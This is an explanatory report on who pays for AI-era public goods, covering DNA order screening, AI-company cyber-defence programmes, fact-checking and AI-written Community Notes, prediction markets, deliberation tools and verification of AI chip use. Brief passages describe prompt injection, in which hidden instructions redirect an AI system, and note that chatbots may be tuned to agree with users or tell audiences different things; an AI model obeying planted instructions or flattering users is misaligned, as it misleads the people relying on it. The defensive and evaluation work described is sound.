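Screening DNA orders has an even weaker commercial case. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If this adds $5 to a $100 order, a manufacturer that skips the check can charge less, and an honest scientist receives the same DNA either way. Screening benefits everyone who might otherwise catch an engineered disease. Either manufacturers must absorb the cost or a law must require all of them to screen, so that none can undercut the others.

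Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, voluntarily screen DNA orders at their own expense. SecureDNA, a Swiss nonprofit foundation, offers manufacturers free screening software. This removes much of the expense, but manufacturers still have to choose to use it and donors have to keep funding it. Some governments buy vaccines and other biodefence products, but those purchases do not give anyone a reason to screen orders.

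### What AI companies give away

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to fill some of these gaps with their own models. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos Preview. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

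Anthropic offered participants in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, according to CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. In August it set up a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a permanent programme through which security professionals can apply for access to its most capable models.

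Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, addresses the shortage of maintainers by paying security experts to check reported flaws and prepare repairs. Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs the work with OpenAI, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the experts found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 code changes across 19 projects in the first week.

In late August 2026, more than 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for collective action against AI-driven cyberattacks. They urged governments and companies to give operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced AI, and asked for more government funding. IANS, a security research firm, notes in *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) that the letter contained no financial commitments. None of the 116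 signatories was a hospital or water utility. Summer Craze Fowler, an IANS expert, argued that access to models is useless without staff who can build controls around them, and asked who was doing that at a local water company.

A few days later, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, giving priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It also began a trial to train state and local government staff to use the models, working with an organisation that shares information about cyberattacks among those governments. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems they are defending.

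The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the $1 billion includes no cash. AI companies sell computing at a profit, so credits cost them less than their face value. An organisation that learns to use a model for free may also pay for it later, which gives the companies a commercial reason to offer credits. OpenAI also had reason to want defenders prepared, because on the day of the announcement it released GPT-6 Astra, a model in its "Critical" category for cyber capability.

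The gift may not last, because OpenAI aimed to have defenders use up the $1 billion in six months. A water utility that comes to rely on the service will then need another subsidy or have to pay for it from its own budget.

### Two proposals for public money

*Operation Patchlight* asks for $2.4 billion over three years from government, philanthropy and industry. Of this, $1.4 billion would pay nonprofits to find and repair flaws in open-source code, and would also pay the people who check the repairs. The other $1 billion would fund grants to companies and nonprofits that build AI tools for hospitals, utilities and similar organisations. IFP hopes the grants will draw private investors into a market they now neglect. It also wants AI companies to provide free or cheap AI worth at least $1 billion a year for five years.

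The face value of OpenAI's commitment matches the first year of that last request. The government money has been harder to get. In 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to fund open-source developers, small businesses and utilities. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that better security will otherwise spread slowly among these groups because they often lack money, urgency and expertise.

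*The Great Refactor* addresses memory errors, in which programs written in C and C++ read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory that they should not touch. These errors account for an estimated 70% of the security flaws in such code. The newer language Rust rules out most of them before a program runs. IFP proposes to use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. A focused research organisation, a time-limited nonprofit team funded to build one defined technology, would do the work for about $100 million.

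IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws and that each exploited flaw causes $4.8 million in losses, an average of $24,000 per flaw. It also assumes that each flaw costs another $3,000 to repair. To save $2 billion at $27,000 per flaw, the project would have to remove about 74,000 flaws, or one for every 1,350 lines of code. If it removed a tenth as many, it would save $200 million, still twice its cost. These estimates may be too high because, as IFP acknowledges, attackers who lose one way in will look for another.

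Even if the $2 billion figure is right, a company that bore 3% of the losses would save only $60 million, so it would not pay the project's $100 million cost alone. Microsoft already uses AI to translate its own code, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, funds research on translation methods. But translating shared libraries and persuading people to adopt them has no natural buyer. IFP suggests that technology companies could cover 30–40% of the cost and that government could pay much of the rest. IEEE Spectrum listed finding the money among the project's main challenges.

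### How far commercial security protects everyone else

Security that one company pays for often helps others. If a bank finds a flaw in Linux and contributes a fix, every Linux user can install it. Anyone can use the fixes for the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws that Anthropic described. CSIS notes that small businesses that move their data to a large cloud provider can expect the same protection as big corporations. This may be the cheapest help available to a small firm, since its ordinary fees include a share of the provider's security costs.

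However, a patch only helps those who install it. If hospital equipment takes 491 days to be updated, an attacker who can exploit a newly disclosed flaw in nine hours has well over a year to use it. Publishing a patch can make things worse for slow users, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Cloud services also do little to protect the machinery inside a waterworks, where CSIS expects upgrades to be expensive and some solutions to be specific to each site. Better protection for rich targets may also push criminals toward poorer ones.

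Commercial security probably protects better against ordinary criminals than against states. Most companies buy enough protection to make an attack unprofitable, but an intelligence service that wants the weights of a particular AI model does not need to make a profit. AI companies can start with products developed for banks, which a large commercial market makes better and cheaper, but someone still has to pay for any extra protection that only a few AI companies need.

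### Products that become features

Many of the new security products may not survive as separate businesses. Care expects tools that scan AI models for hidden dangers to become features of larger security platforms. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Care expects developers to build protection against this into AI models and the software that connects to them. He thinks products that control what an AI agent may do while it is working are more likely to last as a separate category.

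Security vendors have already begun to consolidate. Cisco, 1Password and Check Point moved in 2026 to acquire young companies that secure AI agents and the accounts those agents use, and Cyera bought one such company, Oasis, for $1 billion. Customers have encouraged this consolidation. SecurityWeek reported that tighter budgets in 2025 led companies to buy from fewer vendors under larger contracts.

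Such sales are often too small to cover a venture fund's losses on its failed investments. That could discourage investment in narrow products, but the tools can survive the sale, and the buyer can offer them to far more customers than a start-up could reach.

Competition from platforms and AI developers may also make some tools cheaper. Willem Delbare, Aikido's chief executive, says of detecting flaws that "AI has commoditized it overnight." Cheaper detection hurts companies that sell nothing else, but it helps hospitals that could not afford it before. Delbare thinks the hard part now is getting repairs into working systems, a service Aikido sells to companies. Volunteer maintainers and small hospitals need the same help but have much less to spend.

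## Who pays for AI tools that help the public judge what is true?

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five products that would help people work out what to trust. Most look affordable to run, at least for widely read material. But much of their value would go to people who never chose to use them, so it is unclear who would buy them.

Context notes would extend Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, to any web page. Users of X write corrections to misleading posts, and a correction appears under a post once readers across the political spectrum rate it helpful. Rhetoric highlighting would underline sentences that mislead or misrepresent a source. Reliability tracking would rate speakers on their past statements. Tests of epistemic virtue would score AI systems on honesty, for example by checking whether a chatbot changes its answer to flatter the user. Provenance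 tracing would let a reader follow a claim back to the original evidence.

Most of the users below are Forethought's suggestions. The payers are guesses, based on who has both a motive and a budget.

| Product | Likely first users | Who else would gain | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context notes | Social media users | People who would have heard the false claim second-hand | Platforms, volunteers |
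| Rhetoric highlighting | Writers, journalists, legislative staff | Their readers | Employers |
| Reliability tracking | Finance companies, heavy social media users | Anyone who relies on public figures' statements | Finance companies |
| Tests of epistemic virtue | Journalists, AI developers | Everyone who uses chatbots | Donors, AI developers |
| Provenance tracing | Scientists, makers of specialised AI systems | Readers of research and news | AI companies, research funders |

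Forethought guesses that checking one short post with a good AI model costs between 1 and 10 cents. A platform that checked its million most-read posts every day would therefore spend between $4 million and $37 million a year, which a large social network could afford.

Highlighting rhetoric costs more. Marking up everything a person reads in an hour, about 30 pages, would cost at least $1, or about 3 cents a page. If 50,000 people each ran the tool on the same news article, together they would spend at least $1,700. The newspaper could run it once for about 3 cents and show everyone the result, but it has little reason to buy a tool that points out its own exaggerations.

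Forethought recognises that these tools do the most good when they reach many people, but that most people won't go looking for them. It suggests building them into platforms that people already use, or selling them to experts whose work reaches the public. It also mentions a consumer product that protects people from manipulation, which might sell the way antivirus software does. But a virus can empty the buyer's bank account, while a false belief about immigration or vaccines often harms other people more than the person who holds it.

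### Fact-checkers and their largest customer

Fact-checking organisations already do by hand much of what context notes would automate. For years their largest customer was Meta, which paid them to check posts on its platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram. Nearly 160 projects, about a third of the world's total, were in Meta's programme in early 2025, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States.

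The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Meta supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. Grants supplied 46.2%. About three-quarters of the organisations had budgets below $500,000, and 76% described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis.

In the same year, 62% of the organisations gained audience, while 45.3% lost revenue. Almost all (96.4%) let anyone read every fact-check for free, so a larger audience brought in little extra money.

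Lead Stories, an American fact-checker, has earned far more from platforms than from advertising. Its *Financial Information & Funding Sources* reports that running the website cost about $301,000 in 2019. Advertising brought in less than $25,000, or 8% of the cost, while Facebook paid $359,000. By 2024 the company's income had reached $4.5 million, most of it from Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

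Lead Stories took in $5 million in 2025, even though Meta's payments to it ended that April. It has so far survived that loss because ByteDance, the source of most of its revenue in 2026, kept paying. Logically Facts, an Irish fact-checker, lost its revenue from both Meta and TikTok and stopped publishing in 2025.

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 10 new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when its author took a buyout. Still, 437 projects were active in June 2026, only about 4% fewer than a year before and more than twice as many as in 2016. Divided equally among them, Cyera's $400 million funding round in September would have given each project about $915,000, more than most spend in a year.

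Platforms pay for fact-checks when it suits their interests, which can change quickly. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may even gain politically, unlike a bank, which exposes itself to thieves if it stops buying security software. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) calls Meta's decision to stop paying fact-checkers in the United States a sop to the Trump administration.

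In September 2026 Meta said it would test its own version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked it not to replace fact-checking with the notes, according to *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (Geo News, 2026).

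Meta says its American notes now label twice as many posts a day as the old programme did. But volunteers choose what to correct, and they choose differently from professionals. Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for posts on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer and needed time. The low figure suggests that unpaid volunteers are a poor substitute for professionals when somebody needs a particular claim checked, though it doesn't mean that the notes are wrong or useless.

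### Corrections written by bots

Since July 2025, X has let people connect AI systems that write Community Notes, though human volunteers still vote on which notes appear. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the American think tank R Street, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total, between September 2025 and March 2026. Volunteers rated 18% of the AI notes helpful enough to display, more than double the rate for notes by humans.

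The AI writers' share of the notes that readers see then grew very quickly. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It describes the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers.

Hobbyists can afford to run AI bots that write Community Notes. At $1 per note, the 24 accounts in R Street's study would have spent about $1,300 each over the seven months. That price is ten times Forethought's upper estimate, to allow for web searches and for posts that turn out to need no correction. Some hobbyists also share their work. For example, Young explains how one of these bots works and gives away the code in *World's First AI Community Note*.

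This is an exception to the claim that shared knowledge depends on donors, at least if "donors" means foundations. A public good can survive without a customer if it is cheap enough for a few enthusiasts to fund. But the writers depend on X, which displays the notes, recruits the voters and publishes the data. X could close the programme as easily as Meta closed its own. If three or four of the eight leading operators lost interest, readers could lose a large share of their corrections within days.

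### Keeping score on pundits

Earlier projects also tracked commentators' reliability. The website PunditTracker graded their predictions (KUOW's radio interview with co-founder Sanjay Ayer, *Grading The Predictions Of Pundits*). PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, launched PunditFact in 2013 with support from the Democracy Fund and Craig Newmark. It gave each commentator a report card showing how many of their checked statements were true. PunditFact still exists as a project of the nonprofit Poynter Institute and has issued about 1,300 verdicts, mainly on facts rather than forecasts.

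The economist Robin Hanson, in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), recounts a well-connected reporter's claim that a major media firm in the Washington area abandoned a big project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. This is second-hand evidence about an unnamed company, but it fits Hanson's broader argument that people follow pundits more for wit, prestige and a sense of belonging than for accuracy.

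Free forecasts for the public have struggled too. FiveThirtyEight made election models popular, but its owner, Disney, laid off about two-thirds of the staff in 2023 and closed the site in March 2025, according to CJR's *Super Model* (2025).

Hanson's argument also applies to private buyers. He tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on things like sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that these markets were cheap and more accurate than their existing methods, but still did not want them. A manager who has promised to finish a project by June may not welcome a public record showing that the staff expect October. So a tool that would benefit a company as a whole can fail because the person deciding whether to buy it would look worse.

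People pay for checked records when someone with money insists on them. In *The 80% Forecasting Solution*, Hanson points out that companies hire auditors because investors demand checked accounts. Nobody in a similar position demands a checked record from a television commentator.

### What prediction markets sell

The largest sums in this field have gone to prediction markets. On these exchanges, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a government shutdown trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance of a shutdown at about 30%. Anyone can see the price without trading, so the forecast is a public good.

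Kalshi, the leading American exchange, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $40 billion, up from $22 billion in May, according to *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026). Two weeks later it was reportedly discussing another round at $65 billion. 金融界's *IPO前再融一轮！传Kalshi再启私募融资，估值冲至650亿美元* (2026), which reported those talks, puts Kalshi's revenue at more than $5 billion a year at its current pace. Its rival Polymarket was raising money at a valuation of about $21 billion, according to 董's *估值半年翻倍！Kalshi完成10亿美元融资，最新估值400亿美元*.

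Kalshi's valuation is more than three times Cyera's, but this is weak evidence that investors will fund tools for shared knowledge, because Kalshi's customers pay to trade, and mostly to bet on sport. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) estimates that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. Revenue from everything else now exceeds $1 billion a year, about a fifth of the total, but that includes bets on cryptocurrency prices and other financial bets. Professional investors are a growing part of the business. By September, about 500 institutions used Kalshi, and they accounted for a quarter of trading, excluding market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell).

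The Asterisk article examines how much this betting adds to public knowledge. Its author, who once built Google's internal prediction market, has a competitor's interest in the answer as the head of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting and research. The article classes 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket as potentially useful to someone other than a bettor. Trading in this smaller group peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 American election and fell to about $466 million by early 2026, while sports betting grew enormously.

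Some of the useful prediction markets work well. People have traded $3.8 billion on 2,821 markets that track risks such as wars and bank failures. During the 2026 war with Iran, energy traders and shipping companies could follow the odds, and newspapers reported them to the public. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, but market odds implied a 58% chance of strikes that week, and the strikes took place.

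Subjects that do not interest bettors get much less attention. Kalshi opened weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations in 2021, but they attracted an average of only $8,000 each. One of them put the chance of a surge in German cases at 3%, a week before the surge arrived with the Omicron variant. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the forecasts. The exchanges produce forecasts that benefit the public mainly on subjects that paying customers also want to bet on.

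A comment under the 2026 post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* points out another problem with bets on human survival, which is that the winnings may be unusable after a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a nuclear strike this year is 4%, and in a quarter of those cases the financial system collapses and money becomes worthless. A bet on a strike then pays usable money only 3% of the time, so traders will offer about 3 cents for a $1 contract that should cost 4 cents. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so readers could learn nothing about that risk from the price.

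### One client or everyone

Other companies sell knowledge more directly. FutureSearch sells AI-generated forecasts and research. Elicit, which began as a nonprofit project, sells a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. A drug company that buys such an assistant is paying to save its scientists' time. If a $100-an-hour scientist saves five hours a month, the saving is worth $6,000 a year, whether or not the tool improves public understanding.

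A finding can sell for a lot to a single client but for almost nothing as a public product. Suppose an AI system examines 2,000 public statements by the head of a car company and finds that new models arrive an average of a year later than promised. By Forethought's estimates, the work would cost a few hundred dollars at most. A hedge fund, like the trading firm in the blockade example, might pay $200,000 for exclusive access to the finding. If the finding were free online, customers and suppliers could plan better and the executive might promise less, but the fund would not pay for it.

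Forethought suggests starting reliability tracking by selling assessments of this kind to finance companies. If the contract allowed it, a company could sell its ratings first and publish them afterwards. A fund that has already made its trade is hardly harmed if the finding is published six months later, and a reliability record built over many years loses little of its value in that time. Delayed publication can't work for warnings of war, which are useless once the war has begun.

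Rhetoric highlighting could also begin as a private product. A law firm or scientific publisher would pay for a tool that catches misquoted sources before they cause embarrassment, and readers would benefit too. Provenance tracing might start with companies that build AI systems for fields where errors are expensive. In both cases, commercial customers could pay for most of the technology. Only the public version would lack a buyer, and it would still need hosting, maintenance and protection from people who try to manipulate it.

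Donors largely fund the tools that private demand does not support. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money, has spent an estimated nearly $100 million on forecasting, according to the post that proposes to stop funding it. The recipients include the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecasting website Metaculus and Sage, which develops forecasting tools. Donors also support newer work, for instance through the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship for people who build epistemic tools.

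### Forecasts that are free but little used

A forecasting company may have a commercial reason to give some of its work away, because a public record is good advertising. In January 2024, FutureSearch entered AI forecasters in a play-money prediction market, where they outperformed most human traders. But a company that wants to prove its skill will prefer questions with quick, clear answers, such as what inflation will be next month, over questions such as how likely a great-power war is in the next 20 years.

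Metaculus has published thousands of free forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years. The Asterisk article, written by a former chief technology officer of the site, describes these forecasts as well calibrated (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) but says they have had minimal effect on institutions. Free riding can explain why nobody paid for the forecasts, but not why so few organisations used them.

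The critical post concludes that forecasting isn't very useful and that donors should stop funding it. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money site Manifold, argues that after so much spending there should be clear examples of better decisions. The author was not persuaded by one commenter, who reported using market odds on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference centre and what emergency supplies to keep.

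The lack of use is a serious objection to treating every unfunded epistemic tool as a market failure. It isn't conclusive, because Hanson's reluctant managers also refused forecasts they believed to be accurate, and because officials can rarely decide what to do from a probability alone. But it means that paying for public forecasts is not enough. Somebody also has to fit them into how a ministry or company makes decisions, which usually requires a willing client.

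### Chatbots as a by-product

General chatbots avoid some of these difficulties. People already use them for work, school and advice, and enough subscribe to support the service. Someone who wants to know whether a tariff will survive in court can ask in ordinary words, get an explanation along with the forecast, and ask a follow-up question. The Asterisk article predicts that most people will prefer this to a price on Polymarket, even if the chatbot is less accurate.

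X users often ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, in public replies whether a post is true. In February 2026, X also introduced notes that Grok drafts and volunteers improve, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). These notes are the clearest case of a commercial product supplying something close to Forethought's context notes.

Most chatbot answers, however, reach only the person who asked. If a million people separately learn that a minister's claim is false, some will vote differently, but the minister may never be publicly corrected. Forethought expects most of the benefit of its tools to come from deterring dishonesty, which works best when everyone knows that everyone else can see the record. Private checking could still deter some dishonesty if it became so common that politicians assumed voters were doing it.

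Chatbots also draw on reporting and fact-checks that other people pay for. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, only 2.9% of organisations had a formal agreement with an AI company, and 62.8% did not block AI companies from copying their websites. Microsoft pays Lead Stories to use data from its articles, so a market for fact-checks can exist, but it is tiny. If more fact-checkers close, chatbots will have fewer original fact-checks to draw on.

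Users can't easily judge how truthful a chatbot is, and a company may earn more from a model that agrees with its customers than from one that corrects them. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes independent evaluators who would publicly report how truthful each system is and test whether it tells different audiences different things. An AI developer might buy such tests privately to improve its model. It has much less reason to pay for a public ranking that could put a competitor first, and an evaluator that took the developer's money would be harder to trust.

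## Who pays for negotiation, deliberation and verification tools?

Companies already pay for some coordination tools, such as software that collects the opinions of large groups and software that negotiates with suppliers. Far fewer buyers want similar tools for a national debate or a peace conference. Tools for checking how a rival uses its AI chips had hardly any market until AI companies and governments began to discuss slowing AI development.

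### Seven kinds of builder

Polis, one of the best-known deliberation tools, asks participants to write short statements and vote on one another's. The software then groups people who vote alike and picks out statements with support across the groups. A nonprofit maintains Polis and lets anyone use the code for free. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which uses a language model to draft a statement that a divided group might endorse, then revises the draft in response to criticism. They had Google's models and technical staff, resources that a small nonprofit cannot match.

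In a commentary in the Cambridge journal Data and Policy, Nathan Davies and Flynn Devine sort the builders of AI tools for citizen participation into seven types.

| Type | Organisation | Main customers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic experimenters | Small, new nonprofits | Public bodies and charities | DeliberAIde, Frankly |
| Democratic pioneers | Established nonprofits | Public bodies and charities | Polis, Decidim |
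| Process providers | Small and medium-sized companies | Public bodies and charities | Delib, GoVocal |
| Dual-use innovators | Small and medium-sized companies | A mixture | Remesh, Dembrane |
| Opinion brokers | Large companies | Businesses | YouGov, Ipsos |
| Corporate labs | Teams inside technology companies | Public bodies and charities | Google's Jigsaw, Microsoft's Plural Technology Collaboratory |
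| State innovators | Teams inside governments | Public bodies | Britain's i.AI, Taiwan's PDIS |

Davies and Devine based this conceptual map on desk research and conversations with practitioners, and they did not count the organisations of each type or add up their money. The map helps explain why two similar tools might develop differently, but it can't show what share of the field depends on donors. Both authors have taken paid work in the field, and Devine has done consultancy connected with the nonprofit behind Polis and with Remesh.

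### Remesh and Cortico

Davies and Devine divide the money into public funding, philanthropy and market finance, which includes venture capital, loans and a company's own revenue. Research councils have helped fund academic projects such as the Deliberatorium, but they rarely pay to turn a prototype into a service for wide use. Nonprofits depend on donors, and because the field is small, a few large donors can also steer what everyone works on.

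Two organisations with related products show how differently investors and donors pay. Remesh lets an organiser ask a large group open questions and quickly see which answers have the most support. It has raised more than $40 million, including a $10 million round explicitly aimed at the $71 billion market-research industry. Cortico, a nonprofit that came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds a platform for listening to what people in a community say about local life. It received a $2 million grant from the Knight Foundation.

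One grant is not Cortico's whole budget, so these figures don't measure the gap between Cortico and Remesh. But investors would prefer Remesh because its market is larger. In the earlier example, a venture fund needed its best company to be worth about $2.1 billion. If Remesh were valued at ten times its annual revenue, it would need sales of $210 million a year, or 0.3% of its $71 billion industry. If Cortico charged each city $20,000 a year, it would need 10,500 cities to earn as much.

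### How commercial clients can change a tool

Some founders who want to serve the public begin with business clients because they can't raise enough from donors. Davies and Devine argue that this choice affects the first product and possibly the company's later direction. Investors may press a company to put private revenue first or to avoid politically sensitive subjects.

A snack company that wants to know which of three flavours appeals most to people under 30 needs quick answers that it can sort by age and keep secret from competitors, but it doesn't need the participants to understand one another. When a city is deciding whether to close a street to cars, shopkeepers and cyclists should hear each other's reasons. The losing side is also more likely to accept the decision if anyone can check how the software summarised the discussion. A start-up with one engineering team will probably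 build the age filters before a public record of how summaries were made. The city could still buy the product, but it would get a fast opinion poll rather than a discussion that the public can check.

The difference is clearer now that some companies use language models to generate the answers customers or citizens might give. A snack company could accept simulated customers if they predicted sales well enough, but a simulated shopkeeper can't agree to a compromise on behalf of a real one.

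Davies and Devine do not show that commercial clients changed Remesh in this way. Such clients can help a civic tool by paying for translation, security and technical support that a city would want too. Becoming a company can also help a builder win public contracts. Davies and Devine cite German evidence that some civic technology groups take a commercial form because officials consider companies more reliable than nonprofits.

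### Who uses deliberation tools

Davies and Devine distinguish four groups of adopters: governments, civil society organisations, grassroots movements and private companies. Governments are major clients, but they mostly rely on surveys and focus groups run by large, established firms, partly because their purchasing rules favour such firms. Think tanks and charities try new tools in pilot projects, which usually end when the funding runs out. Grassroots groups have sometimes adopted tools before officials did, as with vTaiwan and Better Reykjavik, but most such efforts struggle to grow.

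Technology companies occasionally use deliberation tools to help govern their own products. Meta has used a Stanford University platform, and Anthropic used Polis in 2023. Davies and Devine regard these as exceptions. Most companies that want to hear from the public still buy surveys and market research.

A company has a stronger financial reason than a town to buy tools that shorten meetings, because it pays for its participants' time. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes "fast facilitation", in which an AI system privately interviews between three and 300 people, maps where they agree and differ, and proposes decisions until one has broad support. If 20 managers who each cost $100 an hour would otherwise spend six hours in meetings, and the tool cuts this to two, their employer saves $8,000. If 2,000 residents each save four hours in a planning dispute,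 the total benefit may be far larger, but none of it appears in the town's budget, and the town would have to pay for the software with money it could spend on roads.

### Bargaining with suppliers

Commercial negotiation software is easier to sell. Pactum, for example, sells AI agents that negotiate with suppliers for large companies such as Walmart. A large retailer has thousands of small contracts that its buyers don't have time to renegotiate.

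Suppose a retailer spends $50,000 a year with each of 10,000 small suppliers, and a negotiation typically lowers the price by 2%, or $1,000. If a human buyer's time costs $1,000 per contract, the retailer gains nothing by negotiating. If software does the work for $100 per contract, the retailer saves $10 million and pays $1 million. The vendor could charge a subscription, a fee per contract or a share of the savings. In each case the retailer pays for savings that were previously too small to pursue, and can check them by comparing the new prices with the old.

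If suppliers simply accept lower prices, the software has only moved the $10 million from them to the retailer. It could therefore earn good money without producing any overall benefit to society. The public claim-checker in the earlier example had the opposite problem, because it could not collect enough of the benefit it produced.

Some deals leave both sides better off. Suppose a supplier borrows at 12% a year and a retailer at 5%. If the retailer pays a $100,000 invoice 60 days sooner, that is worth about $2,000 to the supplier and costs the retailer about $800. If the supplier offers a $1,400 discount in return, each side gains about $600. Software that finds thousands of such exchanges would create value, and similar methods might help two countries find trades that benefit both.

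Forethought expects companies to pay for several other coordination tools, including cheap, neutral arbitration and "background networking". If settling a dispute over a $20,000 order would cost $30,000, the contract isn't worth enforcing, and cautious companies may never sign it. An AI arbitrator that charged $200 would solve this problem if both sides trusted it and courts accepted its rulings. In background networking, AI assistants look for people who would benefit from meeting, and the service could earn fees as brokers do.

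### Why diplomats are harder customers

Diplomats could use much of the same technology in international negotiations, but Forethought expects them to adopt it more slowly than businesses. The neutral system in the automated negotiation described earlier would have to protect state secrets, and Forethought judges that nobody can yet make such a system secure enough.

Another difficulty is that buyers and sellers can sometimes gain by lying about their limits. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for something that a buyer would pay $100 for, and a neutral system always splits the difference. If both report their limits truthfully, the price is $80. If the seller claims to need at least $90, the price rises to $95. But the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, and if it were $85, the false claim would prevent a deal that would have benefited both. Economists have proved that no system can remove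 this temptation in every case without giving up some good deals. Forethought hopes that good design can make lying rarely worthwhile.

A retailer that loses a deal this way can usually find another supplier. Two countries on the edge of war have nobody else to bargain with, so they need a much more reliable system. They will also use it far less often. Suppose such a system costs $50 million to develop. That is $50 per contract if it is used for a million supplier contracts, but $2.5 million per negotiation if diplomats use it in two negotiations a year for ten years.

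Even $2.5 million is trivial compared with the cost of a war. The larger obstacle is that every country in the talks benefits and each would like another to pay. If one country pays for the whole system, the others may also suspect that the system favours that country. A neutral government, an international body or a foundation could avoid that suspicion, but none of them would benefit much. The builder would also have trouble proving that the system works. A retailer can compare thousands of results, but a foreign ministry might have only a handful of past talks to study, each with different parties and stakes.

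Forethought also notes that some of these tools could use a lot of computing power, so without outside support they may mainly help the rich. A large company could afford a skilled AI negotiator that a small country or a tenants' association could not.

Some coordination tools have willing buyers, but the institutions they monitor may not cooperate. In Forethought's "structured transparency", AI systems would compare a public institution's internal records with its public statements and flag contradictions. The British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, might have come to light earlier with such a tool. Auditors and inspectors could buy a simple version to speed up work they already do. A stronger version would need continuous access to records. Institutions may resist this, so legislators may have to require it.

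### Checking how others use AI chips

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power their companies use to train new AI models, each would want proof that the other was complying. But neither would let foreign inspectors read its companies' code. IFP's report on automated AI research describes four kinds of verification technology that might help.

Metering devices attach to a data centre's existing equipment and record a few signals, such as power use, that let an inspector infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Chip mechanisms are secure components inside the chips that can confirm facts about how the chips are used without revealing private data. Spot checks re-run a small sample of the reported computing jobs to see whether the results match. An AI inspector is an AI system that both sides trust to read confidential records, report only whether the agreement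 has been broken, and then wipe its memory.

Spot checks can be cheap. If 1% of a company's reported jobs are false and an inspector re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But re-running reported jobs won't reveal data centres that the company never reported, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for them.

Some devices would work with chips that companies already own. Network taps, for instance, record a data centre's traffic, or short fingerprints of it, for later checking. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that engineers could add them to any existing AI data centre, unlike mechanisms built into the chips.

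None of these technologies is mature, and very few people work on technical AI verification. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, the number is barely 50 worldwide. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by one of the two nonprofits that hosted it, but the workshop covered a broader subject and many attendees may mostly do other work.

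If each of the 50 people costs $300,000 a year, the field's annual payroll is $15 million. Equipment could cost more than that. IFP estimates that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. It concludes that most of the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop on its own.

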